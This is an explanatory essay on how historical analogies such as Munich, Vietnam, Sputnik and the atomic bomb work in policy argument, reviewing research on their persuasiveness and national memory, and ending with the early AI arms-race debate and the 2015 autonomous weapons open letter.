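# Historical analogies in the policy debate about AI risk, and how different countries receive them

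## What a historical analogy does in a policy argument

Politicians, officials, company heads and researchers often argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing the present with an episode of the twentieth century. They liken AI to the atomic bomb, the competition between the United States and China to the Cold War arms race, and a rival's technical success to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. They liken a concession to a threatening power to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Each comparison is usually meant to support a policy. People use Munich to argue for firmness, and they have used the bomb to argue both for international inspection and for a crash programme. But the effect of an analogy also depends on what the audience remembers, and an audience in Tokyo, Delhi or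 Beijing may remember the episode differently from the speaker in Washington, or not at all.

### The inference and its parts

A historical analogy is an inference that a present situation, because it resembles a past episode in one respect, will resemble it in another. The standard treatment is *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's study of how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam. Khong writes the inference as a proportion, AX:BX::AY:BY. The speaker knows that event A had features X and Y and that event B has X, and infers that B will have Y.

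His example comes from 21 July 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were discussing whether to send a hundred thousand troops to South Vietnam. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador there, lost patience with the one colleague who opposed it and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Here A is Munich, B is Vietnam, X is Western indolence and Y is a world war.

In Lodge's remark, Munich is the source episode and Vietnam the target. The analogy also needs a mapping, which specifies who or what in the source stands for whom or what in the target. Czechoslovakia stands for South Vietnam, Hitler for the communist powers, and the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain for Johnson if he declines to fight. The analogy also needs a next victim, which Johnson named in a private note quoted in *Beware of Munich* (Khong 2021): "To give in = another Munich. If not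 here—then Thailand."

The proportion does not guarantee that X caused Y. If indolence led to war in 1939 only because the opponent was Hitler, then indolence in 1965 is no reason to expect a world war. The test of an analogy is therefore whether the differences between the two cases affect the link between X and Y. Merely finding differences is not enough. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* cites the historian David Hackett Fischer's remark that a "perfect analogy" is a contradiction in terms, since two episodes alike in every respect would be the same episode.

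A metaphor is looser than an analogy. Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, cites a definition of metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things that have something in common, whereas an analogy is supposed to predict or explain. He then uses the two words more or less interchangeably, on the ground that people process them in similar ways. A frame is looser still. It presents an issue so that some features stand out, and it need not refer to the past. Calling an AI system a "product", for example, brings consumer-safety law to mind.

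An institutional model is a proposal to copy the design of an existing body. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation gives two examples. "An FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator, means government inspection and approval, while "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's association, means self-regulation. Such a proposal can rely on a historical analogy. Someone who proposes an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, assumes that AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that made inspection possible.

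### Six tasks, and Vietnam in 1965

In Khong's account, leaders use an analogy to define the situation they face, judge what is at stake and find a response. They then use it to evaluate that response by predicting whether it will succeed, judging whether it is morally right and identifying its dangers. The three episodes that counted most in 1965 led to different answers, summarized roughly below. Dien Bien Phu was the French garrison in Vietnam whose fall in 1954 led to France's withdrawal.

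| Task | Munich, 1938 | Korea, 1950 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Expansion by an aggressive dictatorship | A communist attack on the southern half of a divided country | A war of independence against a foreign army |
| Stakes | World war | The safety of allies and the worth of American promises | Too small to justify a long war |
| Response | Early resistance by force | American troops | No large land war |
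| Chance of success | Good, if the West acts in time | Good: South Korea survived | Poor |
| Morality | Wrong to concede | Right to defend the victim | Doubtful, with Americans in the place of a colonial army |
| Dangers | Those of delay | Chinese entry into the war | Defeat and withdrawal |

The only dangers in the Munich analogy come from failing to act, so it can justify almost any amount of force. The Korean analogy also includes the danger of using too much force, and Khong gives it the greatest weight for that reason. In 1950 General Douglas MacArthur refused to stop his troops short of the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, protesting that to do so would be appeasement. China then entered the war. Leaders who had that in mind could send an army to South Vietnam and still hold back from the heaviest attacks on the North, which is more or less what Johnson did.

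Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, listed President Johnson's formal choices in a memorandum reproduced as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*: withdraw on the best terms available, hold on with about 75,000 troops while the position probably weakened, or expand. George Ball, the under secretary of state, dissented. In a paper excerpted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, he called a land war in South Vietnam "a catastrophic error" and urged a tactical withdrawal. He passed on General de Gaulle's opinion that Vietnam was a "rotten country" to fight in, but most of the excerpt doesn't rely on France's experience there, including its defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Ball wrote that the government in Saigon was a travesty, that its people were sick of war, and that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, were deeply committed.

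Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) reproduces a memorandum to Johnson of 30 June 1965 that nevertheless examined the French comparison sceptically and point by point. It began by distinguishing the American position from that of France, which had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule. That is a proper test of the analogy because it addresses the cause of the French defeat. The Munich analogy was accepted more easily. Lodge made it in one sentence, and Khong recounts that Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, without effect.

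Johnson's advisers may have used analogies to reach their decision, or only to justify it afterwards. Khong argues that leaders do think with analogies. He relies on interviews with senior officials and on declassified papers, and he counts analogies used in private separately from those used in public. Johnson's note is good evidence of this kind because he was writing to himself and had no one to persuade, but it is not conclusive. Richard Ned Lebow and Feng Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, observe that political actors also invoke lessons to sell policies they favour on other grounds, and The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* holds that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners. It is harder to tell whether analogies shaped people's views on AI, because most of the available record consists of speeches, essays and testimony.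 These are evidence of what the speaker expected to persuade, but only weak evidence of how the speaker reached a view.

### Why leaders choose badly

Before Khong, the historian Ernest May argued that makers of foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly", as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls. In *"Lessons" of the Past*, published in 1973, the year American forces left Vietnam, he wrote that they take a recent case, assume the present will follow the same course and prepare for the last war. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a psychological explanation in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people learn most from events they lived through, especially early in their careers, and from events that mattered greatly to their country. They also remember what happened better than why it happened, so they think of a vivid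 case first and don't examine its causes.

In an extreme case, Woodrow Wilson feared early in the First World War that quarrels over shipping would lead to war with Britain, as they had in 1812, partly because he and James Madison were the only Princeton men to have become president. Several of Khong's other cases form a sequence in which the lesson drawn from one disaster at times contributed to the next. British and French leaders blamed the First World War on overreaction and rigid diplomacy, and this reading contributed to their conciliation of Germany in the 1930s. Munich discredited conciliation. In 1950 President Truman saw the aggressors of the 1930s in North Korea's invasion of the South, and the lessons of Munich and Korea together helped lead the United States into Vietnam. By the 1980s Reagan administration officials were calling critics of their Nicaragua policy appeasers, while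 the critics predicted another Vietnam.

A lesson also has to catch on with people who never experienced the event, and whether it does depends little on its accuracy. Lebow and Zhang propose that lessons spread when they are simple, call for action rather than restraint, and make the nation look virtuous. They give examples but do not claim to have tested these propositions. Munich fits all three. Khong adds that Munich rests on a counterfactual nobody can check, that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler, so a speaker is free to assume that firmness would have worked.

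A policy can turn out well even when the history behind it is wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had in mind Barbara Tuchman's account of how Europe's leaders stumbled into war in 1914. Lebow and Zhang think the account was mistaken but probably had a good effect, because it made him cautious. Accurate history can also mislead. France built the Maginot Line, its fortified eastern frontier, on the sound observation that defence had held the advantage in the First World War, but by 1940 the technology had changed. The usual remedy, from Richard Neustadt and May's *Thinking in Time*, is to state openly how the present case is like the past one and how it is not. The memorandum of 30 June shows a limit of that advice, which is that officials can apply the test carefully to the analogy they dislike without applying it to the one they prefer.

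### Fifty-five analogies for AI

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI is the fullest inventory of analogies for AI. It lists 55 in five groups, which describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, a moral patient), what it is used for (a weapon, a companion) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). Each analogy draws attention to some policy problems and away from others.

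He finds that such comparisons matter at five stages of policymaking:

- **Innovation.** In the early 1950s Soviet ideologists condemned cybernetics and the likening of people to machines, which turned research away from "thinking machines"; the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.
- **The study of impacts.** Lawyers who saw software code as akin to legal text found it easier to study.
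- **The regulatory agenda.** The definition of AI that an analyst picks affects which country appears to be ahead.
- **The policymaking process.** The American military's habit of calling the internet a "space", a domain of conflict like land or sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command.
- **Legislation and the courts.** If judges treat a chatbot as a search engine, its maker may escape liability for what it writes; if they treat it as a provider of content, the maker may not.

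These illustrations, many of them from other technologies, do not show how large the effect is. Maas is careful about this too. He cites an experiment in which people who read about crime as a "virus" were more inclined towards public-health remedies than those who read about it as a "beast", but a majority still preferred law and order.

Maas's definition allows for comparison with a historical event, but none of the 55 entries on his list is a named event such as Munich or Sputnik. The closest are nuclear weapons, as an example of a strategic asset, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This is probably because his entries mostly describe what AI is, whereas Munich and Sputnik concern what states do to one another. Unlike calling AI a "black box", comparing a situation to Munich requires casting states as the aggressor, the victim and the weak-willed bystander.

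### What the audience brings

When a historical analogy has actors in it, its effect on a foreign audience depends on whether they know the episode, what lesson they draw from it, and which actor they identify with.

A listener must first know the episode, because the proportion fails for someone who has never heard of Munich and so has no Y to carry over. But people who know the episode can still draw different lessons from it, even within one country and one generation. Johnson's advisers saw Korea as a case of successful resistance, yet General Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded there, concluded that America should avoid land wars in Asia. Lebow and Zhang note that he used this rule to oppose intervention in Vietnam. The Rockefeller Foundation essay likewise describes Korea as the quagmire in the 1965 debate, with only Munich used to argue for escalation.

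The same historical event can have opposite meanings depending on which side the audience identifies with. Dien Bien Phu is a warning to people who identify with France but a victory to a Vietnamese audience. Lebow and Zhang suggest that the wish for a flattering past may explain why books on the Second World War sell so well in Britain and the United States but not in France, Italy or Germany. The Rockefeller Foundation essay asserts that Americans, Chinese, Indians and Europeans use materially different metaphors for AI, but provides no measurements to support this.

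Commentary and speeches can show what lesson a writer or speaker draws, but finding out what the wider public knows or whose side it takes requires asking people. Even for elites, the record is lopsided. Khong described the lessons that American decision-makers favour but left it to specialists on Chinese foreign policy to say which ones China's leaders prefer. His earlier book contains one Chinese example. According to leaked notes of a meeting in the spring of 1989, Deng Xiaoping told colleagues that the student protesters' demands were "altogether the same stuff" as the rebels' conduct in the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976). Deng had lived through that upheaval, and Khong reads his decision to crush the protests as an attempt to prevent its return.

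## Before AI: appeasement, war memory and the evidence on persuasion

In September 1938 Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, where about three million German-speakers lived. Neville Chamberlain flew to Germany three times in two weeks to prevent a war. At the last meeting, in Munich on 29 and 30 September, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed that German troops would occupy the region in stages. France had promised by treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, but the Czechoslovak government was excluded from the talks and accepted the terms rather than fight alone. Chamberlain told a London crowd that he had brought "peace for our time". In March 1939 German troops marched into Prague. In September they invaded Poland, and Britain and France declared war.

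### From Suez to Ukraine

Until then, "appeasement" had been a respectable word for settling grievances. Afterwards it meant conceding to a threatening power in the hope of avoiding conflict, and politicians began to cite "Munich" as an argument against doing so. An essay in The New Republic, written during the Ukraine crisis of 2022, traces that argument through seventy years of disputes, including the Korean and Vietnamese cases in the previous section.

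Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis of 1956, had a personal stake in the comparison. He had resigned as Chamberlain's foreign secretary in 1938 in protest at concessions to Mussolini. When Gamal Abdel Nasser, the ruler of Egypt, moved to take control of the Suez Canal, Eden told President Eisenhower that this repeated Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland twenty years before. The opposition leader, Hugh Gaitskell, likened Nasser's conduct to that of Mussolini and Hitler, and the French thinker Raymond Aron called Nasser "Hitler on the Nile". Britain and France attacked Egypt but had to withdraw under American pressure.

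Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair told a doubting colleague, "You are Chamberlain, and I am Churchill." During the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, several European intellectuals asked in *Le Monde* whether it was a new Munich. Senator Ted Cruz called President Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran "the worst betrayal since Munich". In 2022 the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, said there was a "whiff of Munich" in the diplomacy over Ukraine.

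Benjamin Netanyahu has probably made the comparison more often than anyone, but he hasn't always given Israel the same role. In a 1995 book he compared Israel to Czechoslovakia and the West Bank to the Sudetenland. The New Republic's essayist wonders whether that would make the Jewish settlers there the Czechs or the Sudeten Germans. In the Israeli journalist Ari Shavit's summary of Netanyahu's outlook on Iran, Iran is Nazi Germany, Israel is England and Netanyahu is Churchill. Moving Israel from Czechoslovakia's position to England's also changes the advice, from finding allies who will keep their promises to finding the will to fight.

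The essay's claim that every appeal to Munich in more than seventy years has led to disaster is too strong. South Korea survived. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein was another Hitler, and the war that followed drove Iraq out of Kuwait within weeks. Opponents who called the Iran agreement a new Munich failed to stop it in 2015. Counting failures in this way is also problematic because leaders invoke Munich in crises that are already dangerous, and some of those would have ended badly whatever the analogy.

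The conference paper *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* supports the view that leaders use the analogy to justify decisions they have already taken. It also describes the historian Göran Rystad's idea of a "Munich Syndrome". Rystad argued in 1982 that American leaders in the Cold War fitted every conflict into a rigid scheme of two opposing camps, which left them very few policies to choose from. If presidents use the analogy to sell a policy, they are free to drop it, which they are not under Rystad's explanation.

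### What Chamberlain could have done

Khong pointed out that nobody can check the usual lesson, but many historians doubt that a firmer Chamberlain would have stopped Hitler. Chamberlain's chiefs of staff had advised him in the spring of 1938 that Britain and France could not save Czechoslovakia from defeat. The Royal Air Force had only just begun to receive Spitfires, and radar stations covered only part of the coast. France had no serious plan for an offensive into Germany, the governments of Canada and South Africa did not want to fight over the Sudetenland, and the United States stayed out. On this view, Chamberlain gained a year in which Britain built the air defences that held in 1940. He also gained a more united country, since by 1939 hardly anyone could deny that the government had tried to keep the peace. If this view is right, we can learn something from Munich about Hitler, who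 wanted a war, but little about concessions in general.

Defenders of the lesson reply that Germany made better use of the year. Churchill argued in his memoirs that Britain and France were worse placed against Germany in 1939 than at the time of Munich. Czechoslovakia had more than thirty divisions, and it lost its border fortifications with the Sudetenland. When the Germans took the rest of the Czech lands, they acquired the Škoda arms works and several hundred tanks, some of which they used against France in 1940. Germany's western defences were unfinished in September 1938, and a group of German officers was discussing a coup if Hitler ordered an attack, though nobody knows whether they would have acted.

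The reply is serious, but most of it doesn't support the lesson politicians draw from Munich in speeches, that firmness prevents war. Except for the possible coup, the military evidence shows at most that Britain and France should have fought in 1938, when they would have had the Czechoslovak army on their side. That advice makes sense only if war is coming anyway. Anyone who applies it to a present rival therefore has to show that the rival is set on war, and the comparison with Munich can't show this because it assumes it.

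### Cues, roles and missing parts

When a speaker names Munich, the audience can examine the argument. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich found that a resemblance to the past can also affect people's advice when nobody has argued for it. In the last of three studies in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented international crisis and asked how to resolve it. The versions differed in details that were irrelevant to the decision. In one, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the details that recalled the Second World War leaned more towards intervention.

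The sample was only 42 students, and their choices in a hypothetical crisis had no consequences for them. But Gilovich found the same pattern among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who rated hypothetical players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. Coaches judge players for a living, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

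These results concern how people recall a past case. Comparing it with the present is a separate step, and people seem to take more care over it. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) summarise earlier experiments as showing that superficial likeness largely decides which case a person recalls, while the comparison depends more on who did what to whom and why. To study the comparison, they surveyed 122 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began. They asked the students to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to match Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush with countries and people of the Second World War.

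The students disagreed about which wartime country corresponded to their own. Spellman and Holyoak concentrated on the 42 who gave a full and recognisable set of answers. Of these, 23 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and 19 with Churchill. For 34 of the 42, the choice of country was consistent with the choice of leader. Those who chose Roosevelt mostly matched the America of 1991 with the America of the 1940s, and those who chose Churchill mostly matched it with Britain. The choice of country also affected the other matches. Among students who matched America with itself, half of those who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. Among those who matched America with Britain, none did, and most suggested France.

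An American who accepted the slogan "Saddam is Hitler" could therefore favor either Britain's or America's policy toward Hitler. Churchill's Britain stood up to him early, whereas Roosevelt's America supplied the Allies and entered the war only after Japan attacked it. Kuwait could also correspond either to Poland, whose invasion started the war, or to Austria or Czechoslovakia, which Hitler took without a war.

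Another 41 of the 122 gave no match for Bush or for the United States, and nearly all of these left Bush out. The instructions allowed students to write "none" if they saw no good match, so the omissions don't prove ignorance. Still, a third of these students did not complete the comparison in a week when American news media were full of it, so a speaker who expects the audience to work out the remaining matches is assuming a lot.

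### Generations and parties

In the American debate about Iraq in 1990 and 1991, supporters of force compared Saddam with Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam. If people learn most from what they have lived through, as Jervis argued, Americans of different ages should have preferred different comparisons.

For *Historical Analogies, Generational Effects, and Attitudes Toward War in the United States*, Schuman and Rieger (1993) added questions to a monthly national telephone survey from October 1990 to February 1991, so some interviews took place before the war and some during it. Their article on the results, *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, reports that generation had a significant effect on which comparison people found more relevant, and that the comparison was strongly related to support for the war. But generation had only a weak effect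 on support for the war. This may be because age explains only part of the choice of analogy, and the analogy explains only part of the support.

The strong relation between analogy and support could also run the other way, since a person who already wanted war had a good reason to prefer the Hitler analogy to the Vietnam one. Spellman and Holyoak write that it would be no great exaggeration to say the United States went to war over an analogy. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) tested that kind of claim on members of Congress deciding on American policy towards Iraq in 1991. Their result went against much of the literature that credits analogies with shaping such choices. Surveys and voting records cannot fully determine the direction of influence, because nobody assigned the analogies at random.

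Schuman returned to the question during the next war in Iraq. *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam* (Schuman and Corning, 2006) reports a survey of 4,068 people in California, Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas in December 2004. Respondents had to say whether the war was more like the Second World War or Vietnam. About 60 per cent chose Vietnam, 31 per cent chose the Second World War, and the rest were unsure. The response rate was only 11 per cent, but a second survey in Ohio seven months later gave nearly the same result.

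Within each party, people who had been alive during the Vietnam War chose it more often than younger people did. Those who had been adolescents and young adults at the time did not differ reliably from those who had already been middle-aged. This qualifies Jervis's view that early experience carries special weight. Schuman and Corning suggest that youth matters more when people recall an important event unprompted than when they recognise one that an interviewer has named. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period* fits that explanation. It draws on nine American surveys from 1985 to 2010 and on surveys in China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Lithuania and Russia, and it finds good support for the importance of youth in what people recall, but mixed evidence on attitudes towards the two wars with Iraq.

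Party mattered much more than age. Excluding those who were unsure, 84 per cent of Democrats chose Vietnam, against 41 per cent of Republicans. In Schuman and Corning's statistical model, having lived through the Vietnam War multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.6. The odds rose by a factor of nearly 2.9 from Republicans to independents, and again from independents to Democrats, so Democrats' odds were about eight times those of Republicans. Many respondents' choice of historical comparison presumably reflected their opinion of the president and his war.

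People who lived through an event did not necessarily accept the lesson that politicians drew from it. The Bush administration regarded Iraq as part of the war on terror, which it compared to the Second World War. The Los Angeles Times article *WWII Generation Asks What This War Would Be Good For*, published before the invasion, cites a poll in which 58 per cent of all respondents supported sending ground troops, compared with 35 per cent of the generation that remembered the Second World War. Older people may have had other reasons for caution, but the poll is hard to reconcile with the idea that memories of the 1940s made Americans eager to confront the next Hitler.

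### An experiment with an invented president

Random assignment avoids the problem of people choosing the analogy that suits them. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments on 4,444 American adults between April 2023 and June 2024. They recruited respondents online, with quotas to match the population in age, sex, race and region. Each respondent read about a crisis in 2030 and the policy the American president had chosen. Some also read a historical comparison that the president used to justify the policy.

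| Crisis in 2030 | The president's policy | His comparison | Did it raise confidence in his choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | A strong military response | Munich | Yes |
| China builds a military base in Panama | A naval blockade | The Cuban missile crisis | Yes |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar | Military intervention | The Bosnian War | Yes |
| A nuclear dispute with Iran | A limited strike on nuclear sites, without overthrowing the government | The Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War | No significant effect |

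The first study, with 1,166 people, used the crises in Taiwan and Panama, and the second, with 1,809, used those in Myanmar and Iran. The policy and the facts about China and the balance of power were the same whether or not the president gave a comparison. The president's party varied at random. The main question was whether he had "chose[n] the best strategy" for the crisis. Averaged over the three studies, the comparison raised agreement by 7.4 percentage points, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The effect was broadly similar among Democrats and Republicans and among hawks and doves.

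The comparison failed in the Iranian case, where the president cited Vietnam or the Philippines to explain why he would not try to overthrow the government. Neither war gave a reason for the limited strike he ordered instead. Blair and colleagues suggest that an analogy works better the more directly it supports the chosen policy, though they call the evidence for this suggestive. They had also expected familiar wars to be more persuasive than obscure ones, but found only mixed support. To test whether past failures persuade more than past successes, they described Bosnia to some respondents as a success and to others as an intervention that came too late, and found no difference.

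They then asked why the comparisons worked, and tested four possible mechanisms with further questions in the same survey. On average a comparison raised:

- belief that the policy would succeed, by 7.8 points;
- belief that its benefits outweighed its costs, by 5.8 points;
- belief that the president was intelligent, competent and knowledgeable about history, by 14.2 points;
- belief that the United States had a moral obligation to act, by 4.6 points.

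The moral effect was significant only for Munich, as might be expected given its association with the Nazis. The effect on the president's image is by far the largest, but it should be discounted somewhat. In the first study it came mainly from the questions on intelligence and knowledge of history, and respondents who have just seen a president cite history are likely to think he knows some. The measure of costs and benefits is weak because answers to its three questions were not very consistent with one another. Even if people who think better of the president also approve more of his strategy, their approval of the strategy may have come first.

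Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that an audience must know an episode before a comparison with it can work. A president can explain the lesson to listeners who don't know the episode, and he may gain something just from seeming to know history. If so, a little-known war could serve almost as well as a famous one, which is consistent with the mixed results on familiarity.

### Compared with what?

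In the first two studies, respondents who did not read a comparison read no justification. The 7.4-point difference could therefore come from the history or simply from being given a reason. The third study, with 1,469 people, was designed to separate these explanations. It reused the Taiwan invasion scenario and added versions in which the president relied on his "gut" or on experts from the Defense and State Departments. In both versions he concluded, much as the Munich analogy implies, that China "has expansionist goals" and that letting it take Taiwan would embolden it.

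The Munich analogy was more persuasive than the appeal to gut feeling, but the difference between it and the appeal to experts was well within what chance would produce. With four groups of perhaps 370 people each, the study could have missed a small difference, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally persuasive. But it gives no evidence that historical analogies are especially persuasive.

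This helps to explain why other researchers have found so little. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier evidence pointed to weak or null effects, and cite two studies. In *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?* (2022), Lucy Barnes and Timothy Hicks examined whether the claim that a government, like a household, must live within its means wins support for austerity. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2024), Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale compared many kinds of argument and found appeals to authority among the most persuasive. It is harder for an analogy to show an effect when it is compared with another argument than with no argument. The third study by Blair and colleagues also found that appeals to expert authority are strong.

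An analogy's effect also depends on the subject. People have usually heard arguments about public spending for years, including the comparison to a household budget, so hearing it once more is unlikely to change many minds, whereas nobody has a settled opinion on a Chinese base in Panama in 2030. But comparisons did increase support for health-care reform in an experiment by Barabas, Carter and Shan (2020), which Blair and colleagues also cite, so the difference cannot simply be between foreign and domestic policy.

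The studies also measure different things. People's judgement of whether a president has chosen well is easier to change than their view on whether the country should go to war. A respondent can respect a president's reasons without wanting the policy, so the Munich treatment could improve judgements of the president's choice without much increasing support for war.

When people have already taken sides in a dispute, their politics can affect how they respond to a historical comparison. *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?*, a conference draft by Boscarino (2016), describes an experiment in which 2,544 American adults read about nuclear power with or without a reminder of past accidents. For most groups, the reminders did not make attitudes significantly more negative. Republicans, who favour nuclear power more than Democrats do, became more supportive of it and more inclined to call it safe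 after reading about the accidents. Blair and colleagues found that in Chile, comparing police brutality with repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already disposed to favour it, such as those on the left.

The fictional president in Blair and colleagues' experiments faced no such dispute, and no opponent answered him. In 1991, opponents soon answered comparisons to Hitler with comparisons to Vietnam. The average effect of 7.4 points is therefore best read as what an unopposed leader gains by giving a relevant historical reason in a new foreign crisis. It is probably an upper estimate for ordinary politics, where opponents have analogies of their own. All the respondents were American, so the experiments don't show how Taiwanese or Chinese readers would respond to a president who compared Taiwan with Czechoslovakia.

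### One war in eleven countries

Schuman and Corning remark in a footnote that most young Americans, but perhaps not most young Nigerians, should recognise "the Vietnam War". The Second World War is a better reference for a speaker with a foreign audience, since almost every country has some memory of it.

Abel, Umanath and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Memories across 11 Nations for World War II*, asked more than a hundred people in each of eleven countries to name the war's most important events, and gave them a recognition test about the war. They found a great deal of agreement, but people also frequently named events that mattered only to their own country, and the Russians' list differed markedly from those of both their former allies and their former enemies. The first survey was in English, so its respondents may have been unusually exposed to British and American accounts of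 the war. A second survey, in the native languages of the former Axis countries, produced the same results, which removes that worry for Germany, Italy and Japan but not for Russia or China.

In a companion study, *Competing national memories of World War II*, Roediger, Abel and colleagues asked 1,338 people from eight former Allied countries and three former Axis ones how much their own country had contributed to the war effort. Accurate answers from the Allied countries would have added up to no more than 100 per cent, but they added up to 309. Russians claimed 75 per cent of the effort, and the British and Americans each claimed more than half. The answers from the former Axis countries added up to 140 per cent. WashU's *National narcissism rears its head in study of WWII* gives the German figure as 64 per cent and the Japanese as 47. When respondents had to divide 100 per cent among all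 the Allies, they claimed less, but the shares that the eight nations gave themselves still added up to more than 191 per cent.

The habit extends beyond this war. Roediger and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which university students in 35 countries estimated their country's contribution to world history. The Russian students put it at 61 per cent, the Indians at 50 and the Italians at 40, and the total for the 35 countries was 1,027 per cent.

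Such figures reveal little about any particular analogy, but they do help show which country an audience identifies with. An American who says that "we" won the war by standing up to Hitler gives the United States a leading role that Russians do not give it. However, *Who won World War II?* reports that when people rated other countries' contributions, they gave the United States more weight than the Soviet Union. An American speaker's version of the war is therefore closer than a Russian speaker's to what third countries believe.

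The same work includes a question about the atomic bombs, which speakers on AI now invoke more often than Munich. In ten of the eleven countries, including Japan but not Russia, most people said that the United States had dropped the bombs to win the war. In seven of the countries, older people agreed with this explanation more than younger people did. The consensus may therefore be weakening, or people may become more likely to accept the explanation as they age.

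Someone in Hiroshima can believe that the Americans dropped the bomb to end the war and still think it was a crime. Polls have long found that far more Americans than Japanese consider the bombings justified. Audiences in both countries will recognize a reference to the bomb, and they will probably agree on why it was dropped. But in the United States the bomb can also represent a scientific project that succeeded before the enemy's did, and people who think first of the bombed city find it much harder to see it that way.

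### Munich in London, Prague and Moscow

There are no comparable statistics for Munich. The evidence below comes from common usage and statements by public figures. It is better evidence of which lessons circulate in each country than of how many people hold them.

In Britain, the story of appeasement is about Chamberlain's decision to give way and Churchill's warnings against it. A British politician who tells it is usually asking colleagues which of the two men they want to be. Tony Blair's remark about them did not mention the Czechs. The American version is much the same. Both countries can identify with the strong state that has the choice, and for a strong state the obvious lesson is to refuse to give way.

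The Czechs had no such choice to regret. They commonly call the agreement the Munich betrayal, and the accompanying phrase, "about us without us", is a complaint against friends more than against Germany. Czechs can conclude from Munich that a small country must never let others negotiate for it, or that the promises of large allies are worth little. After 1948 the Communist government used it to argue that the country could rely only on the Soviet Union. Czechs also have a regret of their own, and have argued ever since Munich about whether their army should have fought anyway.

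These lessons sometimes lead to the same conclusion as the British one, that the West should be firm. Václav Havel, the former Czech president, was among the intellectuals who asked in 2008 whether Georgia was a new Munich. A Czech can make that comparison out of sympathy with a small state that others are about to abandon, without identifying with Churchill. But the Czech lesson also applies where the British one does not, for instance when great powers reach a firm settlement but exclude the country concerned from the negotiations.

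Blair and colleagues cite a study of this part of Europe, *Historical analogies, traumatic past and responses to the war in Ukraine* (2024), by Irena Kalhousová, Eugene Finkel and Jiří Kocián, as evidence that elites outside the United States also form their views on foreign policy from past cases.

Russia has a third version of the Munich story. Soviet accounts presented Munich as an attempt by Britain and France to turn Hitler eastwards, which made the Soviet Union's own 1939 pact with him look like self-defence. In this version, the West is guilty and Russia is in danger. This has allowed Vladimir Putin, as Blair and colleagues note, to use the Munich analogy to justify his aggression against Ukraine, while Western officials were using it to call for Ukraine's defence.

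## 2014–2022: the arms race and the Sputnik moment

The first historical comparison to spread widely in the debate about AI was with the nuclear arms race of the Cold War. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that teams racing to build advanced AI would be tempted to neglect safety. The Pentagon, by contrast, took the Cold War as a model. In November 2014 the American defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for technologies, including robotics and autonomous systems, that would restore the country's military lead. Officials called this the "third offset", after two Cold War programs that had used nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons to make up for the larger Soviet army.

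### From an open letter to a school lesson

In July 2015, AI researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an international conference. The letter presents the choice as "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". It calls for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and are beyond meaningful human control. The signatories argued that if one major power went ahead with such weapons, a race would be almost inevitable, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare materials. More than 34,000 people have signed, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind.

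The letter ranks autonomous weapons with gunpowder and nuclear arms as a revolution in warfare, but says they are cheaper than nuclear arms. That makes a ban harder to enforce, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium and the plants that produce it, but there is nothing similar to look for in a cheap drone's software. As evidence that a ban can work, the letter cites the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Those weapons are closer to autonomous weapons in cost, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

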